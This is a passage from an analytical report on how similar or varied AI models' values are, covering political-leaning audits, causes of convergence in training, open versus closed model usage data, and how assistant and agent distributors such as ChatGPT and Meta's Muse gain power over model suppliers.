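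The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues that had matching polls of American voters. They all strongly supported same-sex marriage, and all opposed the death penalty, on which Democrats are divided. The models differed most on China's political system and its internet restrictions, mostly because of Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen usually wrote favorably about the political system and often wrote neutrally about the restrictions, which every other model tended to criticize.

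*Knowing But Not Doing* reports even closer agreement, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair of its ten models, regardless of where the developer was based. But its 47 human participants also correlated with the models at 0.99. The measure reduces thousands of decisions to average scores on ten broad values, so it may be too coarse to show differences between models or between models and people.

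The stress tests of model specifications seem to show the opposite. They gave 12 closed models from four American companies 300,000 requests that involved trade-offs between values. In one, a manager asks for a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. Claude models put more weight on ethical responsibility, Gemini on emotional depth, and Grok and OpenAI's models on efficiency.

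But the researchers designed these requests to be divisive, so the 70,000 figure doesn't show how often ordinary users would notice a difference. OpenAI's models also disagreed with each other on many requests, although the company trains them all to follow the same published rules. The stress tests and IssueBench are compatible because they measure different things. Models can all treat honesty and helpfulness as good and still differ on which to put first when a manager wants a paragraph without caveats.

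Buyl and colleagues tested 19 models in the six official languages of the United Nations and found clearer divisions by country. American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more highly than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest, giving lower ratings to people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights.

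Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favored figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, while Grok favored national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. These results date from late 2024, before xAI's most notorious changes to Grok's instructions. Buyl and colleagues also subtracted the overall averages before comparing regions, which shows the direction of a difference clearly but hides how much the models have in common.

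A model's values seem to depend less on whether it is open or closed than on who made it. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites one study that placed 96.3 percent of models in the libertarian-left quarter of the Political Compass, and another in which neither size nor openness predicted a model's position. The newest comparison, from November 2026, is in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), which summarizes earlier audits of two closed and two open models because it used AI to score news programs and the choice of model could have affected the results. Of the closed models, Grok leaned conservative and Gemini was more centrist. Of the open models, Meta's Llama 4 leaned about as conservative as Grok, and DeepSeek V3.1 subtly favored authoritarianism and a Chinese perspective.

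Open models may be less varied than their number suggests. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) compares nine models' decisions about cancer treatment and finds that four of the five open-weight models formed a cluster. GLM-5.1 reached the same verdict as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-Plus 80 percent of the time, as often as it agreed with its predecessor, GLM-5. These judgments were medical, not moral, but a hospital that consulted both companies' models would have got fewer independent opinions than it expected.

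*Clash of Languages* (2026) finds that the position a model treats as neutral shifts with the language of the question. People who use the same model in Arabic and in English may encounter different values, even though nobody decided that they should. No language leaned the same way on all 14 topics, though, and the languages hardly grouped by civilization. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, their grouping matched Samuel Huntington's map of civilizations at only 0.02.

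### Why models converge

Models converge on similar values partly because their developers train on large samples of the public web, which contain far more text from some countries than from others. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) cites this imbalance as one reason models tend to share the values of the United States and Protestant Europe.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found the effect in base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Given a bare sentence to complete, these models produced varied metaphors for time, including a rubber band and a worm. But when the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, the base version of Llama 3.1 used a river 87 percent of the time, and the base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 used a thief 85 and 76 percent of the time.

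The metaphors Llama already favored were hard to replace with later training. Fortier and colleagues added an example to Llama's training data that compared time to a sandwich, but the model still favored comparing time to a river. It adopted the implausible sandwich metaphor only after training on the example five to seven times. By contrast, a single example of a metaphor it already favored made that metaphor much more common. The experiment covered five topics and a small set of training examples, so the results may not extend to political opinions.

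Developers also train models on the output of other models, because examples written by people are scarce and expensive. If the original model gives a narrow range of answers, the new one can inherit that range, and several rounds of this can remove the rarest kinds of answer. Developers can also train on AI output by accident, since the web now contains a lot of AI-written text. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training on other models' output may be one reason GPT and Qwen models resemble so many others, but they can't check because the companies don't disclose their training data. Models don't always copy values along with skills, though. The small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output kept hardly any of R1's censorship.

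Developers next have people or automated graders score a model's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Their scoring guidelines tend to include similar virtues, such as honesty and harmlessness. Röttger and colleagues suggest that models may support same-sex marriage because their developers trained them to "encourage fairness and kindness", not because anyone wanted them to sound like Democrats.

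Automated graders can narrow the range further. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human ratings, with 25 people judging each reply or pair of replies. The graders matched these ratings least well when people disagreed or thought the replies were about equally good. A model trained with such a grader learns to prefer one reply even when people would have been happy with several.

Finally, developers tune their models to the same public benchmarks, since customers compare the scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice tests when both are wrong. It excludes questions that both get right because those would make any two good models look alike. The overlap was substantial, and larger for more accurate models. As models improve, asking a second one to check the first may therefore provide less protection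 than it seems to. Benchmarks may also affect values. Buyl and colleagues suspect that Alibaba's wish to do well on international leaderboards helps explain why Qwen was friendlier to the United States and Europe than Baidu's model, which serves the Chinese market.

### What pulls models apart

National law works against this convergence most directly in China, where the state requires public AI services to uphold its values. Elsewhere, developers mostly choose to make their models different. Musk wanted Grok to depart from what he saw as media bias. OpenGPT-X, a German project, designed its Teuken model to reflect European values better than English-centered models do. Teuken was one of the clearest outliers in French and Spanish in the tests by Buyl and colleagues.

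Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, investigated at which stage such differences arise. They compared the base and chat versions of seven small open models on conflicts between two countries. In one scenario, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, and the model has to say which side acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and also asked which side acted less justifiably, so that a preference for the country named first or for a particular word wouldn't be mistaken for loyalty to a country.

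Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. After further training, all three Western models had moved against China and three of the four Chinese models had moved toward it, though with only seven models, a split this lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight. Only the chat version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 ended up clearly favoring China, by odds of about 18 to 1. France's Mistral favored France only when the researchers asked in French, but it rarely gave a usable answer in English, so the comparison is unreliable.

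Together with the work of Fortier and colleagues, this suggests that models get many of their shared ideas from the first stage of training, and that developers make them differ in the later stages. But the division isn't exact. Ko's tests of an American model pointed to ordinary Chinese web text as a likely source of its slant on Taiwan, and Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have leanings that their questions don't reveal.

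A distributor that replaced several assistants with one would probably remove little variety on same-sex marriage or carbon emissions, where the default answers are already similar. It could remove much more on China, or on how far an assistant should go along with a request it considers unwise. The distributor could also prevent people from changing the defaults. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for positive texts, it consistently wrote them on 167 of the 212 issues. It wrote negative texts on 197 when asked, though it often mentioned the other side as well. Most models can thus express far more views than they offer unprompted, but stronger default stances were harder to change.

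## How much AI use runs on open models, and who picks the model?

Open models account for a small share of consumer AI use and a large share of use by developers. Most people use an assistant that runs only its owner's models, usually closed ones. Developers can choose a model for each job, and on one large marketplace they now send most of their text to open models. Companies are the hardest group to measure, because there is almost no public data on the open models they run on their own servers.

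### Consumers use what the assistant's owner provides

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of November 2026, 200 million more than two months earlier, OpenAI's Adam Fry said in an interview that ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) summarizes. Google's Gemini app went from 950 million monthly users in July to more than a billion by August 11, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* (2026). A weekly count misses most people who open an app only once a month, so ChatGPT's lead is larger than these numbers suggest. Adding the two figures would double-count people who use both apps. The Gemini figure covers only the standalone app, but Google also puts AI answers into its search engine, which OpenAI estimates still gets about five times as many searches as ChatGPT.

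*ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that ChatGPT was losing share to Gemini. A share of about half still greatly limits diversity. Its square is about 0.25, so the effective number of value-setters, N, can't go much above 4, even if thousands of small assistants divide the other half. If a second assistant had a quarter of all use, the limit would drop to about 3.2.

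ChatGPT runs OpenAI's models, the Gemini app runs Google's, Claude runs Anthropic's, and Grok runs xAI's. Users can often choose between a fast model and a slower, more capable one, but they can't choose another company's model. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* that OpenAI has published the open-weight gpt-oss family while keeping its flagship models closed.

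Meta's assistant ran for years on Llama, whose weights anyone could download. In April 2026 Meta introduced a new model, Muse Spark, in its apps without releasing its weights. Many of the assistant's users moved from an open-weight model to a closed one without choosing to, and probably without noticing. Before the change, a count of people who use open models would have included all of them, so such counts are poor evidence of how many people choose a model.

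Few consumers would save money by switching assistants. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying ones, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, so roughly eleven in twelve users pay nothing. A cheap open model can't undercut a free assistant. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This helps small newcomers, but it also makes it easier for a company with a billion users to give its assistant away.

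### Developers shop around

The best public evidence on developers comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets software send requests to any of several hundred models through one account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes more than 100 trillion tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) of this traffic. The researchers, who work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had a record of each request, including the model, number of tokens and billing country, but not the text itself. They sorted requests by task using an automatic classifier that OpenRouter applies to about 0.25 percent of them. Most of the analysis covers the year to November 2025, but the task labels start in May 2025.

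Open models handled about a third of all tokens by late 2025. Over the year, Chinese open models averaged 13.0 percent and other open models 13.7 percent. The Chinese share rose from a low of 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025. Use jumped when developers released strong new models and stayed high afterward, which suggests that customers were using the models for regular work and not just trying them out.

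More than half of the open models' tokens went to roleplay, meaning interactive stories and conversations with invented characters. Programming came second, with 15 to 20 percent. Closed models' share of roleplay fell from about 70 percent in May 2025 to 42 percent in the autumn. Closed models still handled most of the programming, and Anthropic's Claude accounted for more than 60 percent of programming spending for most of the period.

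Aubakirova and colleagues think that roleplayers like open models partly because the models have fewer content filters. If so, roleplay is the clearest case of large numbers of people choosing open models for the models' values, or at least because they refuse less. But open models are also cheap, and the records can't show which reason mattered more.

Since then, open models have moved well ahead of closed ones on OpenRouter. The venture investor Tunguz put their share at 69.1 percent of tokens in a mid-2026 snapshot, counting only models that could be named and classified. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimated that Chinese open models alone had passed 50 percent by July.

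These shares overstate how much people depend on open models, for three reasons. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) notes that tokens from premium suppliers can cost 10 to 30 times as much as others. If every closed token cost ten times as much as an open one, the closed models' 31 percent of tokens would make up 82 percent of spending. Free promotions also inflate some counts, as Dataconomy noted about the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5. Finally, programming requests often contain more than 20,000 tokens of existing code, so one programmer running an agent can use more tokens than many people asking short questions.

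OpenRouter is also a small part of the world's AI use. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) puts it at 1 to 2 percent of all tokens but doesn't explain the figure. If that is about right, open models on OpenRouter account for roughly 1 percent of the world's tokens. Customers who want only GPT or Claude can buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so OpenRouter attracts people who want something else. *Economies of Open Intelligence* rejects OpenRouter as a measure of open-model use partly for this reason. It also cites a November 2025 estimate by Nagle and Yue that closed models have 80 percent of usage and 95 percent of revenue. The usage figure may be out of date after the growth of 2026.

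On OpenRouter, the customer picks the model for each request. When the customer is a company with an app, the app's users get whichever model the company's programmers chose.

### What price can and can't explain

Aubakirova and colleagues also examined whether cheaper models get more use. They plotted each model's total use against its price per million tokens, with both on logarithmic scales, and drew a trend line through the points. The line was nearly flat. A price 10 percent lower went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, which corresponds to

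use ∝ price^β, with β between about −0.05 and −0.07.

On this line, a model that costs half as much as another would be used only 3 to 5 percent more. The researchers concluded that demand responds weakly to price and that closed developers can therefore keep charging more.

The trend line can't support that conclusion because it compares different models, not the same model at different prices. Better models usually cost more, so differences in quality can hide the effect of price. Suppose a strong model costs $2 per million tokens, a weak one costs 20 cents, and developers use both equally. The line between them would be flat, but if the strong model's price fell to 20 cents, developers might move all their work to it.

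Demand also affects price, since a company with a popular model can charge more for it, and one with few customers may cut its price to attract more. To learn how users respond to price, a researcher would have to follow the same models through price changes unrelated to quality or demand, such as the end of a promotion planned long before.

Aubakirova and colleagues expect price to matter more as models become equally good. The growth of open models in 2026 fits that expectation. Asplund found that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60 percent as customers moved to cheaper Chinese models. But those models were also improving quickly, so this finding doesn't separate the effect of price from that of quality either.

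### What downloads show about open models

Hugging Face's download records cover far more models than OpenRouter does, but they are a weaker measure of use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download per user per day and leaves out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Most of its comparisons also exclude downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. One popular program, for example, downloads the same small model whenever its developers test a change.

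Downloads of open models became less concentrated and then more concentrated again. Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 percent of downloads. In 2021 the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, was between roughly 0.3 and 0.6 for developers and countries, the same as if downloads were split equally among about 1.7 to 3.3 of them. After the release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that hobbyists could adapt at home, thousands of them published their own versions, and the share of downloads going to developers outside the top twenty rose from 20 percent to more than half. Concentration began to rise again in 2025 as downloads shifted to DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

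China overtook the United States at about the same time. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found the same change in a narrower set of models, and daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* reports Hugging Face's own figures. China leads in all of these sources, but the size of its share differs between them.

| Source | What it counts | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
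| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | New models of every kind, one download per user per day | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| daily.dev | Downloads on Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Lambert and Brand | Every request for about 1,500 leading language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

Much of the disagreement comes from which models are counted. The top row includes image and speech models, and it attributes more than half of all downloads to individuals and international groups with no country. Lambert and Brand count only the main language models and assign each one to the country where its developer is headquartered.

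Their figures also show how few companies make the most popular language models. By March 2026, Qwen had 942 million of about 2.04 billion downloads, and Meta's Llama had 476 million. With those two shares, N would be below 3.8 even if every remaining download had gone to a different developer. By this measure, the supply of open language models is at least as concentrated as the market for assistants seems to be. Other people adapt these models, and Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face count of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, but all of those start from Alibaba's training.

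Downloads are a poor guide to how many people a model reaches. A bank can download a model once and serve 40,000 employees with it, while a test server that fetches a tiny model every night adds 365 downloads a year without serving any users. This inflates the counts of small models most. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models from six rival organizations, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, far too few for a capable general assistant.

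### Who supplies open models, and whether they will continue

Most of the leading open language models now come from Chinese companies. Early in 2026, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* described Qwen as dominant, with a smaller contribution from DeepSeek, and found little adoption of models from newer developers such as Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. On OpenRouter, the lead has changed more often. Tunguz describes it passing from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Moonshot's Kimi, and later to models from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent. American companies still have some successes. Lambert and Brand set download targets for open models by size, and found that large models from OpenAI and Nvidia reached about 17 to 20 times the target for their size.

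The best open models are close to the best closed ones. NeuronFeed, summarizing Mozilla's report, put Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 57 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, compared with 61 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Moonshot and Anthropic both released stronger models in the fall, so that gap is out of date. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro led the open models on a related index, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, but the best closed models were still some months ahead.

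Developers can stop publishing weights, and their reasons for publishing them can change. Xu and colleagues analyze the decision with a mathematical model of two developers and one customer. The first developer sets a fee and decides how open to make its AI model, which the customer adapts for an app. A rival later offers a different AI model. Openness makes the adaptation cheaper, but some of what the developer publishes also makes it easier to switch to the rival. Experience with the first AI model makes switching harder, because much of what the customer learns applies only to that model.

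If customers learn little that ties them to the first model, its developer can't keep them, so it does best to open the model fully and charge a high fee while it can. If they learn somewhat more, keeping them becomes worthwhile, and the developer restricts openness to make leaving harder. If they learn a great deal, the developer can cut the fee and become more open again, since they will probably stay. A law requiring full openness could therefore backfire by ending the low-fee strategy, and customers facing a higher fee might adapt the AI less than before.

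This theory leaves out motives that may matter a great deal, such as national prestige, but it fits the fact that companies open some models and close others. Meta published the weights of Llama but not those of Muse Spark. Alibaba still publishes the weights of many Qwen models and charges customers who run them on its cloud. But Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, in November 2026 without releasing the weights.

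Models that are already public would remain available if new releases stopped, but they lose users quickly, as most developers seem to move on to better models. In January 2025 Meta's models had 37.4 percent of the open-model tokens in the OpenRouter data that Lambert and Brand used. A year later they had none, although the data include only each month's ten most-used open models.

American chip policy could slow new releases from China. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been renting such chips abroad because they couldn't import them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access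 to these rented chips. Its models could then fall further behind closed ones even if it kept publishing all its weights.

### Companies, home computers and national models

Open models also reach people inside organizations that run their own AI. Hugging Face (2026) reports that more than 30 percent of the 500 largest American companies have verified accounts on its site. This is weak evidence of actual use, because an account might serve one team trying out models or a system that every employee uses. For comparison, OpenAI already had more than 9 million paying business users in February 2026.

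Organizations that adopt a model may keep it for a long time. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40 percent of the OpenRouter customers who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 were still using it five months later. Customers who started later left much faster. The researchers think the early group had found the first model that could do a particular job and then built their software around it. Xu and colleagues theorize that the same kind of experience ties a customer to a model.

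When a hospital runs an open model, the hospital chooses what its doctors and patients use. If thousands of hospitals, banks and ministries ran and adjusted their own open models, many more organizations could be setting AI values than do so for consumer assistants, but individuals would have no more choice than they do with ChatGPT.

People who run a model on their own computer choose it themselves, though many get it through an intermediary such as the community around LM Studio, a program for running models at home. Versions repackaged by this community made up 16.4 percent of downloads of new models in the year to August 2025. The models people run themselves are most often small, and OpenRouter can't observe any of this use, as Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge.

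A country can also fund its own model, as Germany did with Teuken and Switzerland with Apertus, which lets it inspect and influence the training. But a ministry, school or company still has to build the model into a product people use, and neither project has an assistant with nearly as many users as ChatGPT or Gemini.

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who run an open model they chose themselves, but download figures allow a rough guess. Qwen and the eight next-largest families in Lambert and Brand's data had about 225 million downloads in February 2026. Even if each download came from a different person, that would be less than a fifth of ChatGPT's weekly users in November. Automated systems make many of the downloads, and some people download several models. If one download in twenty represented a separate person who went on to use the model, there would be about 11 million such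 people. One in five would give 45 million, and one in a hundred about 2 million. These fractions are guesses, and the method misses people who still use a model they downloaded earlier.

This group therefore reasonably numbers between a few million and a few tens of millions of people, or at most about 4 percent of ChatGPT's weekly audience. If it accounted for 2 percent of all AI use, it would add at most about 0.04 to D, the measure of diversity that takes distance into account.

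Many more people, possibly hundreds of millions, use an open model through an employer's system, a roleplay site or DeepSeek's own app, where somebody else chose the model.

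## Why can many suppliers end up behind a few distributors?

When a product becomes cheap and plentiful, its makers can lose power to whoever helps customers find it. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, called this pattern "aggregation theory" in 2015. Economists have described a related effect, in which a platform gains power over sellers because its users use no other platform. If both ideas apply to AI, cheaper and more numerous open models could give distributors more power.

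### How aggregators gain power

In Stratechery's *Aggregation Theory*, Thompson divides a consumer market into suppliers, distributors and users. He explains that before the internet, distributors did best by also controlling supply. A local newspaper owned the main means of delivering news in its city, so it could employ the writers and sell advertisers access to its readers. The internet made delivering an article almost free and let one company serve millions of users directly. Google could then send people straight to individual articles from any publisher, usually without paying the publisher. Readers went to Google first, so publishers had to compete for a place in its results.

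Thompson took part of this idea from the business scholar Clay Christensen, who thought that when one part of a supply chain becomes interchangeable, profits move to another part that is still hard to replace. If several open models can do the same job, the owner of an assistant can swap one for another, so developers can't charge much or insist that the assistant keep the values they trained into the model.

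In *Defining Aggregators* (Stratechery, 2017), Ben Thompson sets three conditions for being an aggregator. The company deals with its users directly, serving one more user costs it nothing, and winning new users gets cheaper as it grows, because suppliers come to reach the existing users and then attract others. A company that doesn't meet all three conditions can still be very powerful. Apple's hardware business doesn't qualify because every phone costs money to make, though Thompson thinks its App Store largely does.

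Aggregators get their supply in different ways. Netflix buys shows, Uber has to check each driver, and Google's search engine gets websites for free. Thompson thinks companies that buy their supply are slower to build and more exposed to richer rivals.

Thompson also argues that users choose aggregators because the service is better, and that breaking one up would probably make room for another. According to a reply in Stratechery, the legal scholar Tim Wu objected that this argument rests too much on an "idiosyncratic" belief that digital markets are fundamentally different. Wu's objection leaves room for ordinary explanations of a distributor's power, such as restrictive contracts.

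### Why sellers pay to reach users

People single-home when they use one provider of a service, and multi-home when they use several. Armstrong's *Competition in Two-Sided Markets* models a market with "competing bottlenecks", where one group wants to join every platform. Armstrong and Wright's *Two-sided Markets, Competitive Bottlenecks and Exclusive Contracts* derives this outcome for a market in which buyers prefer one platform to another but sellers see no difference between them. In this model, platforms compete for buyers by subsidizing them, and sellers get none of the gains from trade.

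An assistant's power over a shop comes from the users the shop can reach only through that assistant. In an invented example, a shop earns $2 from each person it can reach through an assistant, and assistant A has 600 users. If none of them uses another assistant, leaving A would cost the shop $1,200, so A can charge it almost that much. If 400 of them also use assistant B and would find the shop there, leaving A would cost the shop only the $400 it earns from the other 200 users. If all 600 would find the shop on B, A can charge nothing.

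A simple version of this kind of model also shows who gains when AI gets cheaper. Suppose two equally good assistants share a market. Let c be the yearly cost of serving a user, v the amount sellers pay the assistant's owner for access to that user, and t the discount that would win over even the rival's most loyal user. Competition then leads both owners to charge users

p = c + t − v

When a user is worth more to sellers, the owners cut the price further to compete for that user. If c is $30, t is $10 and v is $60, the formula gives a price of −$20. Companies rarely pay people to use a product, so the price stops at zero and the owner keeps v − c, or $30 per user. If cheaper models then reduce c to $15, the assistant is still free and its owner earns $45 per user.

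If sellers pay only $20 per user, the original price is instead $20, and the same saving reduces it to $5 while the owner's earnings stay at $10. So cheaper models can raise the earnings of a free assistant's owner but mostly benefit a paid assistant's customers. The owner of a free assistant can spend its extra earnings on a better product or on becoming the default, as Google does by paying Apple for a place in Apple's browser.

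This calculation assumes there are always two assistants. Cheaper models also let newcomers enter the market, and a newcomer with a good open model may have the same running costs as an established company. But sellers have little reason to pay a newcomer for access to a handful of users, and a newcomer can't undercut a free product. It has to attract people some other way, perhaps with better privacy or different values.

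Sellers don't always do badly when users single-home. Most people use only one computer operating system, and many developers write for several. But the makers of those systems have generally charged developers little and earned their money from users, because they needed the developers' programs to attract buyers. IPdigIT (2020), an economics blog, quotes the German competition authority on platforms' "monopolistic access" to users who single-home, but cautions against concluding that sellers must therefore lose. A shop that pays high fees on two assistants may still earn more than it would if it could join only one.

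### How agents tie users to an assistant

Assistants easily meet Thompson's first condition. People have accounts with ChatGPT or Gemini, and many couldn't name the model that answers them. Personal agents make the relationship with users closer because they act as well as talk. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States and Canada on September 8, 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as proactively helping people meet their goals, which means it also influences which goals and ideas come up. Muse can use other apps to send emails and make payments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026).

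OpenAI announced its own agents, Dots, later that month. Their tasks include scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Voorhees (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s Dots* that they are available inside the ChatGPT app, and reported using one more and more within days. Dots launched on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reported. People who came to ChatGPT for conversation could get an agent in the same app, whose values OpenAI had also set.

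These agents depend on access to accounts held elsewhere. In October, OpenAI let ChatGPT users on free and paid plans connect Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). ChatGPT can then search a user's inbox and change calendar events. But the messages stay in the Apple account, and the user could connect a rival assistant to the same inbox, so connected accounts give an assistant useful data but not exclusive access to it.

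An agent's memory is harder to move. After a year it may include which emails the user ignores, which relative can't eat nuts and how much the user will pay to avoid an early flight. The user can copy these facts into another assistant, but much of the agent's usefulness may come from thousands of small corrections that nobody wrote down. Kapoor and colleagues expect this history to keep people from leaving. A rival with access to the same mailbox and calendar could quickly reconstruct some of it. The strength of the lock-in depends on how much, which is hard to know while the agents are only a few months old.

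Using several chatbots is easy, since many are free and a person can paste the same question into each. Oxera (2020), an economics consultancy, notes that people are more likely to use several platforms when the platforms offer different things, as Netflix and Amazon's Prime Video do, and less likely to when joining takes money, time or effort. Agents take more effort to set up than chatbots, because users have to connect accounts, set spending limits and decide how far to trust them. Two agents managing one calendar could also easily book the same hour twice. Many people may therefore keep asking several chatbots for advice but let only one agent act for them.

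A seller can depend on a single agent even when its customers use several. Someone who tells Muse to buy running shoes probably won't repeat the request to Dots, so a shop that Muse doesn't recommend loses that sale. Opinions work differently, because a person who asks two chatbots about a war can compare the answers.

### Who supplies an assistant, and who pays

Thompson's third condition fits assistants less well. Thompson doesn't count a company as an aggregator if it creates most of its product's value itself, because it can't rely on outside suppliers to attract more users. OpenAI was such a company when ChatGPT began, since people came for answers from its own models.

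In October 2025, OpenAI tried to bring in suppliers by letting companies build apps that work inside ChatGPT. ETCentric's *OpenAI Debuts Features That Make ChatGPT More Like an OS* (2025) describes Spotify, Canva, Figma and Zillow responding to typed requests there. OpenAI told developers they could reach more than 800 million users. Thompson expects aggregators to treat suppliers this way, but these suppliers offered music, design and property services. Developers of rival general-purpose models got no comparable way to replace the model behind ChatGPT. Outside companies can therefore add a great deal to what an assistant does without increasing the number of companies that set its values.

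Meta plans to connect Muse to shops more directly through the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard it is developing with Shopify, Walmart and others that would let a customer's agent deal with a business's agent (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, expected uneven adoption because some businesses don't want to give up their relationships with customers. The standard could help small rivals too if it lets any agent connect on equal terms, but it could shut them out if large shops accept only a few approved agents.

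Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people had set up Muse, that a quarter of them used it daily, and that the average purchase was over $200. About 2.5 million daily users is a much smaller audience than ChatGPT's, but Meta's business plan closely follows the bottleneck model. Muse is free unless users want more computing or more advanced models, and Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when it helps them complete a sale. Meta already earns "several hundreds of dollars annually" from each American user of its apps, and Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more.

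*Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta has promised to keep Muse conversations away from advertising. But a sales fee can still influence recommendations, because Meta would earn more by sending customers to shops that pay. Osmonbekov points out that Muse already gives Meta more influence over which sellers people discover. There is no evidence that Meta has used this influence to favor shops that pay. But a model's recommendations are part of its values, and a sales fee gives the distributor a commercial reason to change them that the developer of an open model wouldn't have.

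### The cost of each answer

Thompson's theory fits AI least well on the cost of serving one more user. Google can show a web page in its results to another person for almost nothing, but an AI model has to compute each answer. Agents cost more still, because they work through many steps and need a computer to work on. Meta gives each Muse user a virtual machine, a simulated computer on its servers, and OpenAI gives each Dot a computer in the cloud.

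This cost helps explain why the agents aren't spreading as freely as social networks did. OpenAI first offered Dots to customers on more expensive plans, then opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2 (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). Osmonbekov describes Muse as expensive to run and reports that Meta spent almost $35 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter, much of it for AI. Meta's operations brought in $2.1 billion less than this spending. These figures cover the whole company, so they don't show the cost of a single Muse task.

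By Thompson's definition, agents aren't pure aggregators. But high running costs may protect big distributors. Thompson excludes Amazon's retail business for the same reason, since each parcel costs money to deliver, but he notes that Amazon has grown so large that its delivery costs keep rivals out. Meta can similarly pay for Muse out of its advertising business, which earned $63.1 billion that quarter. A newcomer with an equally good open model would have to charge users, find an investor or offer a smaller service.

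Running costs also give distributors a reason to use cheap open models for routine requests. More people would then use open models, but the distributor would still set the assistant's values.

As models get cheaper, the marginal cost of answering a simple question is getting closer to the zero that Thompson describes. The cost of running agents may not approach zero soon if companies spend the savings on longer and more complicated tasks.

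### Model hubs and routing services

Companies that distribute models to developers can be aggregators too. Hugging Face deals with its users directly, and model developers upload their work for free because so many users are there. Each new model makes the site more useful, which attracts more users and then more models. Its search results and lists of popular models also affect which models users notice. Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face would give a company that sells AI chips influence over what developers find.

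Hugging Face has less power over its suppliers than Google or Apple has over theirs, because open weights are easy to copy. If it removed a popular model, another site could usually host the same files, and people who had already downloaded them could keep using them. Removal would affect a little-known model more, since most of its potential users might never look for it elsewhere.

Suppliers on OpenRouter compete on price and quality for each job. Developers can name the model they want, and they can move to another service by changing a few lines of code. OpenRouter affects which models they consider, but it doesn't set the values of the one they choose. A routing service has more influence if a customer lets it choose a model for each request automatically. It then decides whether a question about Taiwan goes to a Chinese model or an American one, even if it selects models only to save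 money.

These hubs could become chokepoints for developers without controlling what the public uses. A company that gets its model from one of them may still need a phone, a messaging app or an existing assistant to reach ordinary users.

### Android's open code and Google's licenses

Android, Google's operating system for phones, is the closest precedent for open technology under a distributor's control. Google publishes the code of each new version, and anyone may download it and make an altered version, called a fork. By July 2018 Android ran on about 80 percent of smart mobile devices in Europe and worldwide, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026). The public code covered the basic functions but left out Google's own apps and services. A phone maker needed a license to include the Play Store, where most people got their apps.

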